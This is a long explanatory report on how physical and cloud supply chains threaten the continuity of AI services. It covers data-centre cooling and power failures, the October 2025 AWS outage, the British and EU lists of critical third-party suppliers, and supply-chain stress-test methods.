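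The spare cooling equipment did not prevent the outage either. A spare chiller protects against the breakdown of another chiller, but much less against a procedural mistake that affects the system they share. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reports that CyrusOne later added backup cooling. The company also changed its cold-weather procedures and put more engineers on site. It faced some financial pressure to do so, because Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for the company and data-centre leases often let tenants leave after repeated failures.

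An AI developer could move ordinary chatbot queries to another site more easily than CME could move its order records. But it would need enough free accelerators there, and few companies had them during the 2026 shortage.

### How long water can absorb the heat

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. When the chillers stop, the water already in the pipes and tanks can absorb that heat for a while if the pumps keep running. For a volume of water V, the time before it warms by ΔT is

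t = ρ × V × c × ΔT / P

Here ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,190 joules), and P is the heat that the computers give off each second. Ten cubic metres of water that may warm by 10°C can absorb

1,000 × 10 × 4,190 × 10 = 419 million joules

A hall that uses one megawatt gives off one million joules of heat a second, so the water lasts about seven minutes. Only seven or eight racks of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators use a megawatt.

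When cooling fails, the air in a data hall warms quickly. A hall with 2,000 cubic metres of air contains about 2,400 kilograms of it, and warming that air by 10°C takes about 24 million joules, which a 1-megawatt computing load releases in 24 seconds. The walls and equipment also absorb some heat, so a real hall warms more slowly. In a liquid-cooled rack, where water flows directly over metal plates on the processors, a stopped pump is more urgent than a stopped chiller. Overheating processors slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage, so cooling failures usually interrupt service rather than destroy hardware.

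Seven minutes of backup cooling can be enough after a brief power failure, since many chillers restart within five to fifteen minutes and some newer ones restart faster. It would not have helped at Aurora. Absorbing ten hours of heat from a one-megawatt hall would take about 860 cubic metres of water, roughly a third of an Olympic swimming pool, and a 100-megawatt site would need 34 pools.

Operators can also make the water last longer by using less power. If pausing training runs halves the heat, the same water lasts 14 minutes instead of seven. Pausing loses little work when the training software has recently saved its progress, so a site that handles both training and users' queries can stop the training first to keep the queries running.

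### Transformers, turbines and chillers

CyrusOne could repair its cooling within a day because most of the equipment survived. If a fire destroys a large transformer, the owner may have to wait years for another. The waiting times below are industry estimates from 2025, and demand has grown since.

| Equipment | Some of the main makers | Typical wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, HD Hyundai Electric | About 2.5 years on average in the United States |
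| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power | About 3 to 7 years |
| Large chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin | About 6 months to more than a year |

A transformer changes the voltage of the incoming electricity. Large ones can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers build each to order, and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand around a core of special steel. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. It expected supply that year to fall 30 percent short of demand, and imports to make up about 80 percent of that supply. Hitachi Energy is building a large transformer factory in Virginia, due to open in 2028.

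Most big data centres have more than one transformer, so losing one doesn't necessarily stop the site, but it leaves the site without a spare, possibly for two years or more. Utilities keep some spares and share them through industry programmes, but a spare helps only if its voltage and size match those of the failed transformer.

Gas turbines matter more for new sites than for repairs, because developers increasingly generate their own power when the grid cannot supply it. The three makers in the table account for about two-thirds of the capacity in gas plants under construction. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts of turbines and planned to raise output to about 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. At that rate, the queue would take about four years to clear. The makers have expanded cautiously because earlier booms, such as the one around 2000, left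 them with idle factories.

Gas turbine makers also share suppliers. Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, cast many of the blades for the hottest part of a turbine, where the metal must withstand gas hotter than its melting point. Both also supply jet engine makers. A buyer who switches from GE Vernova to Siemens Energy may still wait for blades from the same foundry. Smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells are often available sooner, but they usually cost more per unit of electricity.

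Chillers are the easiest of the three to replace. More companies make them, and an operator can rent temporary units, as CyrusOne did. But several makers buy oil-free compressors from the Danish company Danfoss. Demand for chillers may grow more slowly than the number of accelerators. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that water at 45°C could cool the company's Rubin systems. In most climates, outside air can cool water to that temperature without a chiller, although operators may still want chillers for hot days and for their other equipment.

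### Waiting for the grid

A new site also needs a grid connection, which can take longer to get than the building takes to construct. Dominion told developers in 2024 that sites of more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years. In Texas, connection requests from large users, mostly for data centres, passed 200 gigawatts in late 2025, more than twice the highest demand the state's grid had ever served.

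Many of the data centres for which developers request power will never be built, because developers ask several utilities and build where they get power first. In July 2025 Ohio regulators let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centres for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The queues of requests therefore overstate future demand, but they still delay projects that will be built.

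Connecting everyone faster could leave too little generation. PJM plans its system so that demand exceeds supply on about one day in ten years. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, which found that in the worst case shortfalls would occur on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times as often. This case assumes that data centres keep growing and new generation does not keep up, which prices, delays and new rules would all make less likely.

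In testimony on file with the Ohio legislature, PJM (2026) outlined one such rule, a plan called "connect and manage" that is due by the end of 2026. In a shortage, data centres that have not supplied their own generation would have to switch to backup power before any homes lost electricity. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* puts the threshold at 50 megawatts. The plan is reasonable for households, but some AI services would depend on diesel generators on days when the whole region is short of power. It also gives developers another reason to join the queue for gas turbines.

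### Very large sites

Companies build very large sites because long queues for grid connections encourage them to get as much as they can from each good one, and because training works best when the accelerators are close together. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers. At roughly 1.9 kilowatts for each accelerator and its share of the server, that would be enough to run about half a million GB300-type accelerators.

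A site of this size could by itself cause a power loss almost two-thirds as large as the one in July 2024. Storing enough water to cool it through anything but a short interruption would also be impractical. Absorbing ten minutes of heat at 946 megawatts would take about 13,600 cubic metres of water, more than five Olympic pools, if the water warmed by 10°C.

Many companies own accelerators, so one large site does not make the market for AI computing look concentrated, but its owner can still lose a large part of its capacity in one accident. Large campuses reduce this risk by dividing their power and cooling among separate buildings, so a failed chiller or transformer stops one hall rather than all of them. This gives less protection against a fault in the shared grid connection, or against a mistake like the one at Aurora if the same staff follow the same procedure in every building.

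## Cloud outages and the British and European lists of critical suppliers

On October 20, 2025, a software fault disrupted many of the services running in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres for more than 14 hours, although the data centres still had power and cooling. In March 2026, drones damaged three of the company's data centres in the Gulf. Many banks and insurers rent computing from Amazon and a few competitors, so Britain and the European Union now list some suppliers as critical third parties and oversee them directly. At the start of December 2026, neither list included a company that mainly develops AI models, though European supervisors expected to add some.

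### How an address record became empty

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides its data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. Customers who want protection from a local failure run copies of their service in several zones.

The outage started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use for their own records. A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), which works like a phone book for the internet. AWS updates these addresses automatically as it adds and removes machines. A program called the Planner draws up lists of current addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, enter the lists in the DNS, each from a different zone. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB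 Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies clashed:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into use.
3. The delayed Enactor finally entered its old list, overwriting the newer one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted all lists much older than its own, including the one that had just come into use.
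5. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

AWS ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed. This redundancy also made the fault possible, because the fault arose from a clash between Enactors.

### Why the outage lasted 14 hours

Programs could find DynamoDB again within three hours. Most of the outage came afterwards, as other systems struggled to recover.

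| Pacific time | Main problem |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Programs cannot find DynamoDB |
| 2:25 a.m. to 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers fail to start or to connect |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which share out requests, drop connections |

AWS's virtual-server service, EC2, keeps track of each physical machine through a lease that it renews every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the first three hours of the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 tried to renew them all at once and fell so far behind that requests expired before it reached them. Suppose a system can handle 100 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 10,000 arrive together. Only the first 500 succeed. The rest expire and rejoin the queue, and the system may never catch up if it keeps processing expired requests.

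AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. New servers then started without working network connections because of a backlog of network settings. Automatic health checks on the load balancers wrongly marked some healthy machines as faulty and removed them, which left less capacity for traffic.

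Virtual servers that were already running kept working. An AI model on one of them could keep answering queries unless it also needed a database or login service that had failed. Companies that needed more servers for the morning's traffic could not start them. The outage lasted from 7:48 a.m. until after 10 p.m. London time.

The outage also kept some users worldwide from logging in to Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, for about an hour and a half, because the software checked their accounts in Virginia. A company that had chosen a European region to avoid American outages could therefore still depend on an American region without knowing it.

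### Two zones at once in the Gulf

AWS builds its availability zones some distance apart so that one fire or flood does not stop them all. During the war with Iran, two zones in the United Arab Emirates failed at the same time despite this separation. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that objects hit a data centre in one zone on March 1, 2026, and started a fire. Customers also reported failures in a second zone, and about 60 AWS services went down. bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that both zones had no power on March 2.

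AWS at first mentioned only "objects", then confirmed that drones had hit two of its buildings in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had also caused damage (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026)). The company expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, and Amazon repeated its advice to move work elsewhere (Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*).

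The Emirates region has three zones. Suppose a bank needs 100 servers and wants to survive the loss of any one zone. It can pay for 150 servers, with 50 in each zone, and still have 100 if one zone fails. If two fail, it has only 50. To survive that, it would need 100 in each zone, which doubles the total to 300. Even then, a strike on the third zone would stop the service.

A backup in Bahrain, several hundred kilometres away, would not have been safe either, because the same war could disable both regions, just as the failure of a shared power line could. A copy on another continent would have been much safer, but laws on where banks keep customer data can rule that out.

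### How a supplier becomes critical

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring banks' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017. It concluded in 2021 that this reliance could threaten stability without more direct oversight, and Parliament created the powers in 2023. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the legal test. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure in the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. It has to consider two things:

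- **Materiality:** how important the services are to essential activities, such as making payments.
- **Concentration:** how many firms use the supplier, and what kind of firms they are.

The regulators usually recommend a candidate. The supplier then has about three months to respond, and the Treasury takes about three more to decide.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also includes an explicit test of substitutability, or how easily firms could replace the supplier. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that European supervisors start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, assess which suppliers are critical, and give each candidate a chance to object.

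Under these tests, a payments company with a small share of the software market can still be critical if several banks would need months to replace it.

A designated supplier in Britain has to manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. Regulators can require scenario tests, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Regulators can also make and enforce rules for designated suppliers. In the EU, suppliers face annual risk analyses and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of EU-level supervisors at about 30, or fewer than two for each company on the first list, though staff from national authorities join them.

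EU supervisors can fine a supplier that refuses to provide information, but the supplier does not have to follow their recommendations for fixing a weakness. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service. Such an order is hard to use against a supplier that is difficult to replace, because it would cause much of the disruption it was meant to prevent.

### Who is on the lists

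Britain's list of critical suppliers began on July 13, 2026, with four cloud companies. Britain added five more suppliers on November 17, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The EU published its first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025.

| Type of company | Britain | EU, first list |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | The same four, IBM, SAP |
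| Financial software, data and payments | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data & Risk |
| Data-centre operators | None | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecoms | None | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Consulting and IT services | None | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Dedicated AI developers | None | None |
| Chipmakers | None | None |
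| Power suppliers | None | None |

OpenAI, Anthropic, TSMC and Nvidia are therefore not on the lists. Regulators can still reach some AI, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and banks can use other developers' models through those companies' clouds. But the British authorities oversee only the services they consider systemic, so a model sold through a designated cloud provider does not automatically come under oversight.

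Chipmakers are absent from both lists because of the tests for inclusion. TSMC provides no services to banks, so the British test would probably exclude it however much the banks' suppliers depend on it. DORA covers only information and communication technology services, so it also leaves out electricity. The companies on the EU list closest to the physical supply chain are its two data-centre operators. CyrusOne, whose cooling failure stopped CME's markets, is on neither list.

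A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* points out that the EU's list also omits CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed Windows computers at banks and exchanges in July 2024. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had a worldwide outage lasting several hours on the day the EU published its list. These two cases suggest that the registers of contracts missed some important dependencies, although a past outage does not prove that a company meets the legal tests.

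AI developers may be added to these lists next. Officials discussing DORA in Paris on December 2 indicated they expected direct oversight of specialist AI companies, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which has also called for AI stress tests, welcomed the first designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

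### What the AI Consortium found

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run an AI Consortium, in which people from banks, technology companies and universities discuss AI in finance. One of its groups studies concentration. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record the group's concern that banks know little about how a supplier's model works or when it will change. Suppliers often update models at short notice. An update that introduces an error could therefore affect many banks at once, even if each had carefully tested the previous version.

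The group also discussed the concentration of computing capacity and expertise, which could limit how well firms respond when a widely used AI service fails. Members of another group questioned the use of kill switches, which shut an AI system down in an emergency, because stopping a faulty system might also stop payments that depend on it.

The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) reports on the concentration group's survey of its members' professional contacts. In the survey, concentration was strongest in models and computing, where firms had few alternatives. Respondents also relied more on AI hosted by suppliers than on models they ran themselves, which can make switching harder. The survey is weak evidence of how common these patterns are because it covered only members' contacts, and the minutes give no figures. The views are the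 members' own rather than the Bank's policy.

A separate group distinguished fast failures from slow ones. An outage at an AI supplier can spread to many firms within minutes, and everyone notices. If the same model makes similar mistakes at many banks, the errors can build up gradually, and perhaps only comparing the banks would reveal them. Research by the European Central Bank found that institutions with shared AI suppliers can face common risks even when they use AI for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)).

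### A service that is running but wrong

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that regulators have mostly asked whether an AI system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair and well documented. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), he distinguishes this from resilience, meaning whether the service keeps running when the system fails. A bank with an accurate, fair and carefully documented model can still be unable to approve a loan if the model's supplier goes offline.

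Shelby sorts AI dependencies by how important they are and by what a firm could do if it lost them. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model in a reasonable time. It is degradable if the firm could continue with a simpler method, such as using staff or fixed rules. It is irreducible if the firm has no workable alternative, and the most dangerous dependencies are both irreducible and important.

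The classification depends on what a firm can do rather than on its written plan. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot for customer service and plans to rely on its call centre if the chatbot fails. If the chatbot works well and the bank cuts call-centre jobs until too few trained staff remain, it loses its fallback even though the plan still lists one. Shelby therefore wants firms to practise working without the AI.

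He also points out that an AI model can get worse while the service appears fully available. A supplier may change the model, or the bank may start lending to a new group of customers for whom the model is inaccurate. Answers still arrive on time and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only whether the service responds will not detect the problem.

A model that keeps running but makes more errors can do more damage than an outage. Suppose a bank's model makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. Over 30 days, it would make 9,000 extra mistakes without any downtime. A two-hour outage would delay about 830 decisions, most of which the bank could process later.

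Shelby proposes setting a limit on errors as well as on downtime, and regularly testing the model on questions with known answers. With 400 test questions a day, the model in this example would normally get about 8 wrong, and about 20 after the change. An alarm set at 16 errors would go off on fewer than 1 percent of normal days and on about 85 percent of days after the change. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble real cases, which is hard to ensure when customers change.

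Shelby illustrates his framework with invented examples and has not tested it at a real firm. He also acknowledges that monitoring is harder when a supplier hosts the model and can change it without notice, an arrangement the Consortium's survey found to be common. The distinction still matters in a hardware shortage, because a supplier that lost part of its capacity might move customers to a smaller model, which would keep the service available but make some of its answers worse.

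### What oversight could improve

The best argument for designation is that a regulator can see dependencies that no single bank can. A bank knows its own suppliers but not how many other banks use them or would need the same backup in an emergency. The EU's registers collect that information. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Treasury figure that more than 65 percent of UK organisations rely on the same four cloud providers.

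The first annual report under the EU's DORA rules found that third parties caused a third of technology failures (*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026)). Better oversight of suppliers would therefore not prevent most failures. But one supplier's failure can affect many firms at once, which a count of incidents does not show.

Regulators can also ask for information that customers have little power to demand. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the knowledge and control of an AI system lies with its developers and other suppliers, so regulation has to reach them too. Microsoft helped to fund the research, yet the argument favours more regulation of companies like Microsoft.

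Testing is the other main benefit. Before the October outage, an outside examiner would have had little chance of finding the clash between two Enactors, which AWS's own engineers had missed. But a test of how EC2 recovers after losing its database might well have revealed the missing procedure. Recovery took up most of the outage, so better preparation could have shortened it considerably. AWS has since said it will add tests of this kind.

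Authorities may struggle to get such tests done abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers, although the list includes some of their European subsidiaries. The October fault was in Virginia, and a subsidiary in Luxembourg or Dublin cannot redesign its parent's systems, so European regulators will need the parent company's cooperation. In November, Britain designated two American companies directly, BlackRock Financial Management and Bloomberg L.P. This may make responsibility clearer, but it does not make it easier to carry out an inspection in New York.

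### Objections and the authorities' replies

Designating a supplier as critical does not create spare capacity. Suppose one AI supplier runs 30 percent of all accelerators and fails while the others are using 90 percent of theirs. The others' idle machines are 7 percent of the total, so they could replace less than a quarter of the lost capacity. A regulator could discover this shortfall in a test, but neither the British nor the European list comes with a cap on dependence or a requirement to hold reserves.

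The authorities reply that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Assigning responsibility doesn't help a bank find accelerators in a year when they are sold out. A bank can pay for reserved capacity or keep a simpler method ready. But if every bank reserved capacity with the same second supplier, that supplier would need to keep enough machines free to honour all the reservations at once.

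Critics also worry that customers might take designation as a seal of approval and move even more work to the listed companies, or assume that the government would rescue those companies. Rachel Blake, the British minister responsible, wrote to the Treasury Committee that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)). The regulators add that designation is not the same as authorisation, and the Treasury can remove a company from the list.

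These statements may not fully control how customers behave. The EU lets companies volunteer for designation, which would make little sense if no company saw a commercial advantage in it. The expectation of a rescue is harder to dispel because it comes from the companies' importance rather than from the list. A government would face pressure to help a cloud company that most banks used, whether or not the company was designated.

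The regimes are also limited to finance. British oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. A hospital that uses the same cloud may benefit if a test leads Amazon to improve a shared system, but it gets no incident reports under the regime. Nobody assesses whether enough capacity would remain for hospitals if banks moved their work first.

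Oversight also weakens further up the supply chain. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors could reach a supplier's own suppliers by examining its subcontracting. For example, they could ask Amazon how long its spare accelerators would last if deliveries stopped, but they could not make TSMC package more chips.

The Treasury has responded to the gaps by saying that the list will grow over time. The law sets no maximum, although the government expects to make few designations. As part of a consultation on fees that runs until January 19, 2027, the regulators are already asking companies that consider themselves likely candidates for data on their income from systemic services (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). At the Treasury's usual pace, an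 AI developer that the regulators recommended in January could be on the list by about July.

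## Stress tests for AI continuity

Officially listing a supplier does not show whether its customers could cope without it. Bank supervisors use stress tests to answer a similar question. An equivalent test for AI would start from accelerators rather than money. Engineers and economists have already developed much of the method by testing a carmaker's suppliers and every firm in Hungary.

### The American bank test of 2009

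In early 2009, investors could not tell which American banks would survive the recession. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies therefore tested the 19 largest, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. They estimated how much capital each bank would have left after a deeper recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mostly shareholders' money, so it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

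The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives the numbers for each step:

1. **Scenario.** Supervisors described a two-year recession worse than most forecasters expected, with higher unemployment and a steeper fall in house prices.
2. **Losses.** In that recession the banks would lose $599 billion, including 9.1 percent of the value of their loans. Even in the 1930s, American banks had not lost that much in two years. The banks had already written off $64 billion of the total when they bought other lenders.
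3. **Resources.** Earnings and existing reserves would cover $363 billion. The rest would come out of capital.
4. **Pass mark.** At the end of 2010, each bank needed Tier 1 capital, a broad measure, of at least 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It also needed common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 4 percent. Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond.
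5. **Action.** Ten banks fell short, by $185 billion in total. Asset sales, new capital and good earnings since the end of 2008 had already reduced the gap to $75 billion. The banks had 30 days to write a plan for the rest and six months to carry it out.

A rough calculation for all 19 banks together, ignoring taxes and dividends, shows why supervisors judged each bank separately. The group started with $413 billion of common equity:

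413 − 599 + 64 + 363 = $241 billion

That is 3.1 percent of the group's $7,815 billion of risk-weighted assets, about $72 billion below the 4 percent mark. The actual shortfall was more than twice as large because the nine banks with enough capital did not have to share any surplus with the other ten. An AI test would face the same problem, since one cloud company's spare accelerators can help another company's customers only if those customers can move.

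In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as Federal Reserve chairman, Bernanke (2009) explains how supervisors got figures they could trust for that year's bank stress test. Each bank described its mortgages in the same format, by type of loan, credit score and year, so supervisors could apply the same loss models to all of them. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test for ten weeks, with access to data and managers that outside analysts did not have. The banks first estimated their own losses, and examiners corrected estimates that were too optimistic.

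The Treasury promised to provide any capital the banks could not raise from investors, so supervisors could publish bad test results without giving depositors a reason to flee. Nine of the ten banks met the November deadline, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, took more government money.

### Removing one supplier at a time at Ford

A carmaker's balance sheet does not show which missing part would stop its assembly lines. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Ford had about 4,400 direct supplier sites and up to ten tiers of suppliers behind them. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the direct sites alone would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date.

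Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, describe a faster method that they developed with Ford. Their model removes one site for as long as it would take to recover. It then searches for the response that loses the least production or profit, by using up stocks, switching to other suppliers and choosing which plants to idle. For a single part, the calculation reduces to

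L = d × t − S − c × t

Here L is the number of parts the company ends up short, d is its daily need, t is the time to recover, S is its stock, and c is what other suppliers can deliver each day. If L is negative, there is no shortage. Suppose a carmaker needs 1,000 sensors a day, has 5,000 in stock and can get 200 a day elsewhere. If its main supplier stops for 30 days, it will be short 30,000 − 5,000 − 6,000 = 19,000 sensors. By the same formula as for a factory's helium stock, its time to survive is 5,000 / 800, or about six days.

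The researchers calculated time to survive because suppliers tend to underestimate how long they need to recover. If a supplier promises to recover in two weeks and Ford could last 20 weeks without it, it hardly matters if the promise is wrong, but Ford needs to question the supplier closely if it could last only three days.

Of the 4,534 sites the team examined, 2,773 could stop without reducing Ford's production, while a stoppage at any of 408 others would have a very high impact. The amount Ford spent at a site did not predict how much damage a stoppage there would cause. One of the hidden risks was a cheap sensor that Ford's purchasing staff had given little attention. Ford also found that it was closely monitoring more than 400 sites that posed little risk.

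Ford's results support the earlier argument that a shortage of cheap inputs can stop production of expensive products. But the model assumes the company responds in the best possible way, which is optimistic in an emergency. Competition for backup supplies is a bigger problem for AI. If a sensor maker fails, some of its other customers may call the same backup supplier as Ford, but if TSMC's packaging lines stop, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all need a replacement on the same day. Simchi-Levi and colleagues say their model can be extended to include this kind of congestion, and an AI stress test would have to include it.

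### Failing every firm in Hungary

A test of one company's suppliers leaves out the damage to other firms. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) tests a whole economy instead. It uses Hungarian value-added tax records from 2017, which show who sold to whom and for how much, to map the links between 91,595 firms. It then simulates the failure of each firm in turn. The failed firm's customers lose an input and its suppliers lose a buyer, and the model passes these losses along the network until they stop spreading.

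The results depend on how a firm reacts when an input runs short. The researchers assumed that manufacturers need some inputs so badly that the scarcest one sets the limit:

output = min(share of input 1 available, share of input 2 available, …)

In the model, a factory with 90 percent of its usual metal but only 50 percent of its usual electronics makes 50 percent of its usual output. Losing a less essential input, such as consulting, reduces output only gradually. The model also treats suppliers with small market shares as easier to replace.

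In the simulation, 32 firms could each disrupt about 23 percent of the country's output, while 99.8 percent of firms could affect less than 1 percent. About two-thirds of the 32 depended on one another so closely that the failure of any one stopped the rest. The others supplied that core. They included energy companies, makers of chemicals and electronics, and firms that repair machinery. Some were tiny compared with others in the group, so a list of the largest companies would have missed them.

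The 23 percent figure is less reliable than the finding that a few firms matter far more than the rest. When the researchers treated every input as essential, the most dangerous group grew to 66 firms, each able to disrupt about 42 percent of output, and the group disappeared when they treated no input as essential. The simulation also assumes that nobody replaces the failed firm's output or orders, an assumption that becomes less realistic as weeks pass.

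A stress test for AI continuity would need a similar judgement about every input, including helium and gallium. It would also need records from many countries, because Hungarian tax data could not show that a Taiwanese packaging line depends on Japanese glass cloth.

### How far real shocks spread

Researchers can check these models against natural disasters, because an earthquake hits some suppliers and spares others regardless of how well they are run. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues compared firms that had suppliers or customers in the area hit by Japan's March 2011 earthquake with firms that did not. They found that the damage also reached customers' customers and suppliers' suppliers. Using a model of the whole network, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points.

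The region was too small to explain the wider slowdown. In *Research shows how supply chain disruptions increased the economic impact*, published by Jesus College, Cambridge, Carvalho describes an area with plenty of fishing, some manufacturing and a nuclear plant, and says supply chains carried the disruption to the rest of the country.

The damage from a disruption also depends on how easily customers can replace the lost input. Barrot and Sauvagnat, in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, compared American companies whose suppliers had been hit by natural disasters with companies whose suppliers had not. Customers of the affected suppliers lost substantial output, especially when the input was specific and hard to buy elsewhere. The losses then spread to the customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit. In AI, a halt in packaging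 would likewise affect SK hynix, which could still make memory stacks but would have fewer places to send them.

Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022), in *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks*, studied American disasters from 1978 to 2017. On average, a disaster that hit a supplier reduced its customers' sales growth by about a quarter, for example from 8 percent to about 6 percent. Companies that bought from more suppliers, places or industries lost less growth.

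These findings are compatible with Hutcheson's result that the chip industry's total sales held up after nine disasters. He measured the whole industry, in which one company's lost sales can become another's gain. The distinction between specific and ordinary inputs also fits the events of 2026. Helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar, and chipmakers replaced most of what they had lost. Nobody could replace TSMC's packaging as quickly, so the average effect of past disasters probably understates the effect of losing it.

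*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) describes a newer approach that tries to forecast such effects. Its model was trained on 15,186 companies in and around the chip industry, with up to 60 quarters of accounts, trade figures and disaster records. It predicts how revenue, inventory and profitability will change at 116 chip companies one and two quarters ahead. Its revenue forecasts for the next quarter had errors 23.6 percent smaller than those of the best competing method, which could help a purchasing manager in a normal year. But the model predicts the likely outcome rather than a severe one, and its data cover only 2010 to 2024, when no disaster stopped TSMC for months, so it is not a stress test.

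### What the authorities have tested

In April 2020, when hospitals were short of masks and ventilators, Harvard Business Review's *We Need a Stress Test for Critical Supply Chains* (2020) proposed that governments stress-test companies that provide critical goods, as they had done with banks after the financial crisis.

Official work on AI has mostly concerned financial markets. The House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must conduct AI-specific stress tests, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI causes. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied for the Bank, where she is a deputy governor. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened and described three kinds of work:

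- analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets;
- adding AI to cyber and operational tests of the financial system;
- simulating whether AI trading agents would herd, meaning that they would all buy or sell at once and make a market fall worse.

The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). Her remaining complaint was the Treasury's delay in designating critical suppliers.

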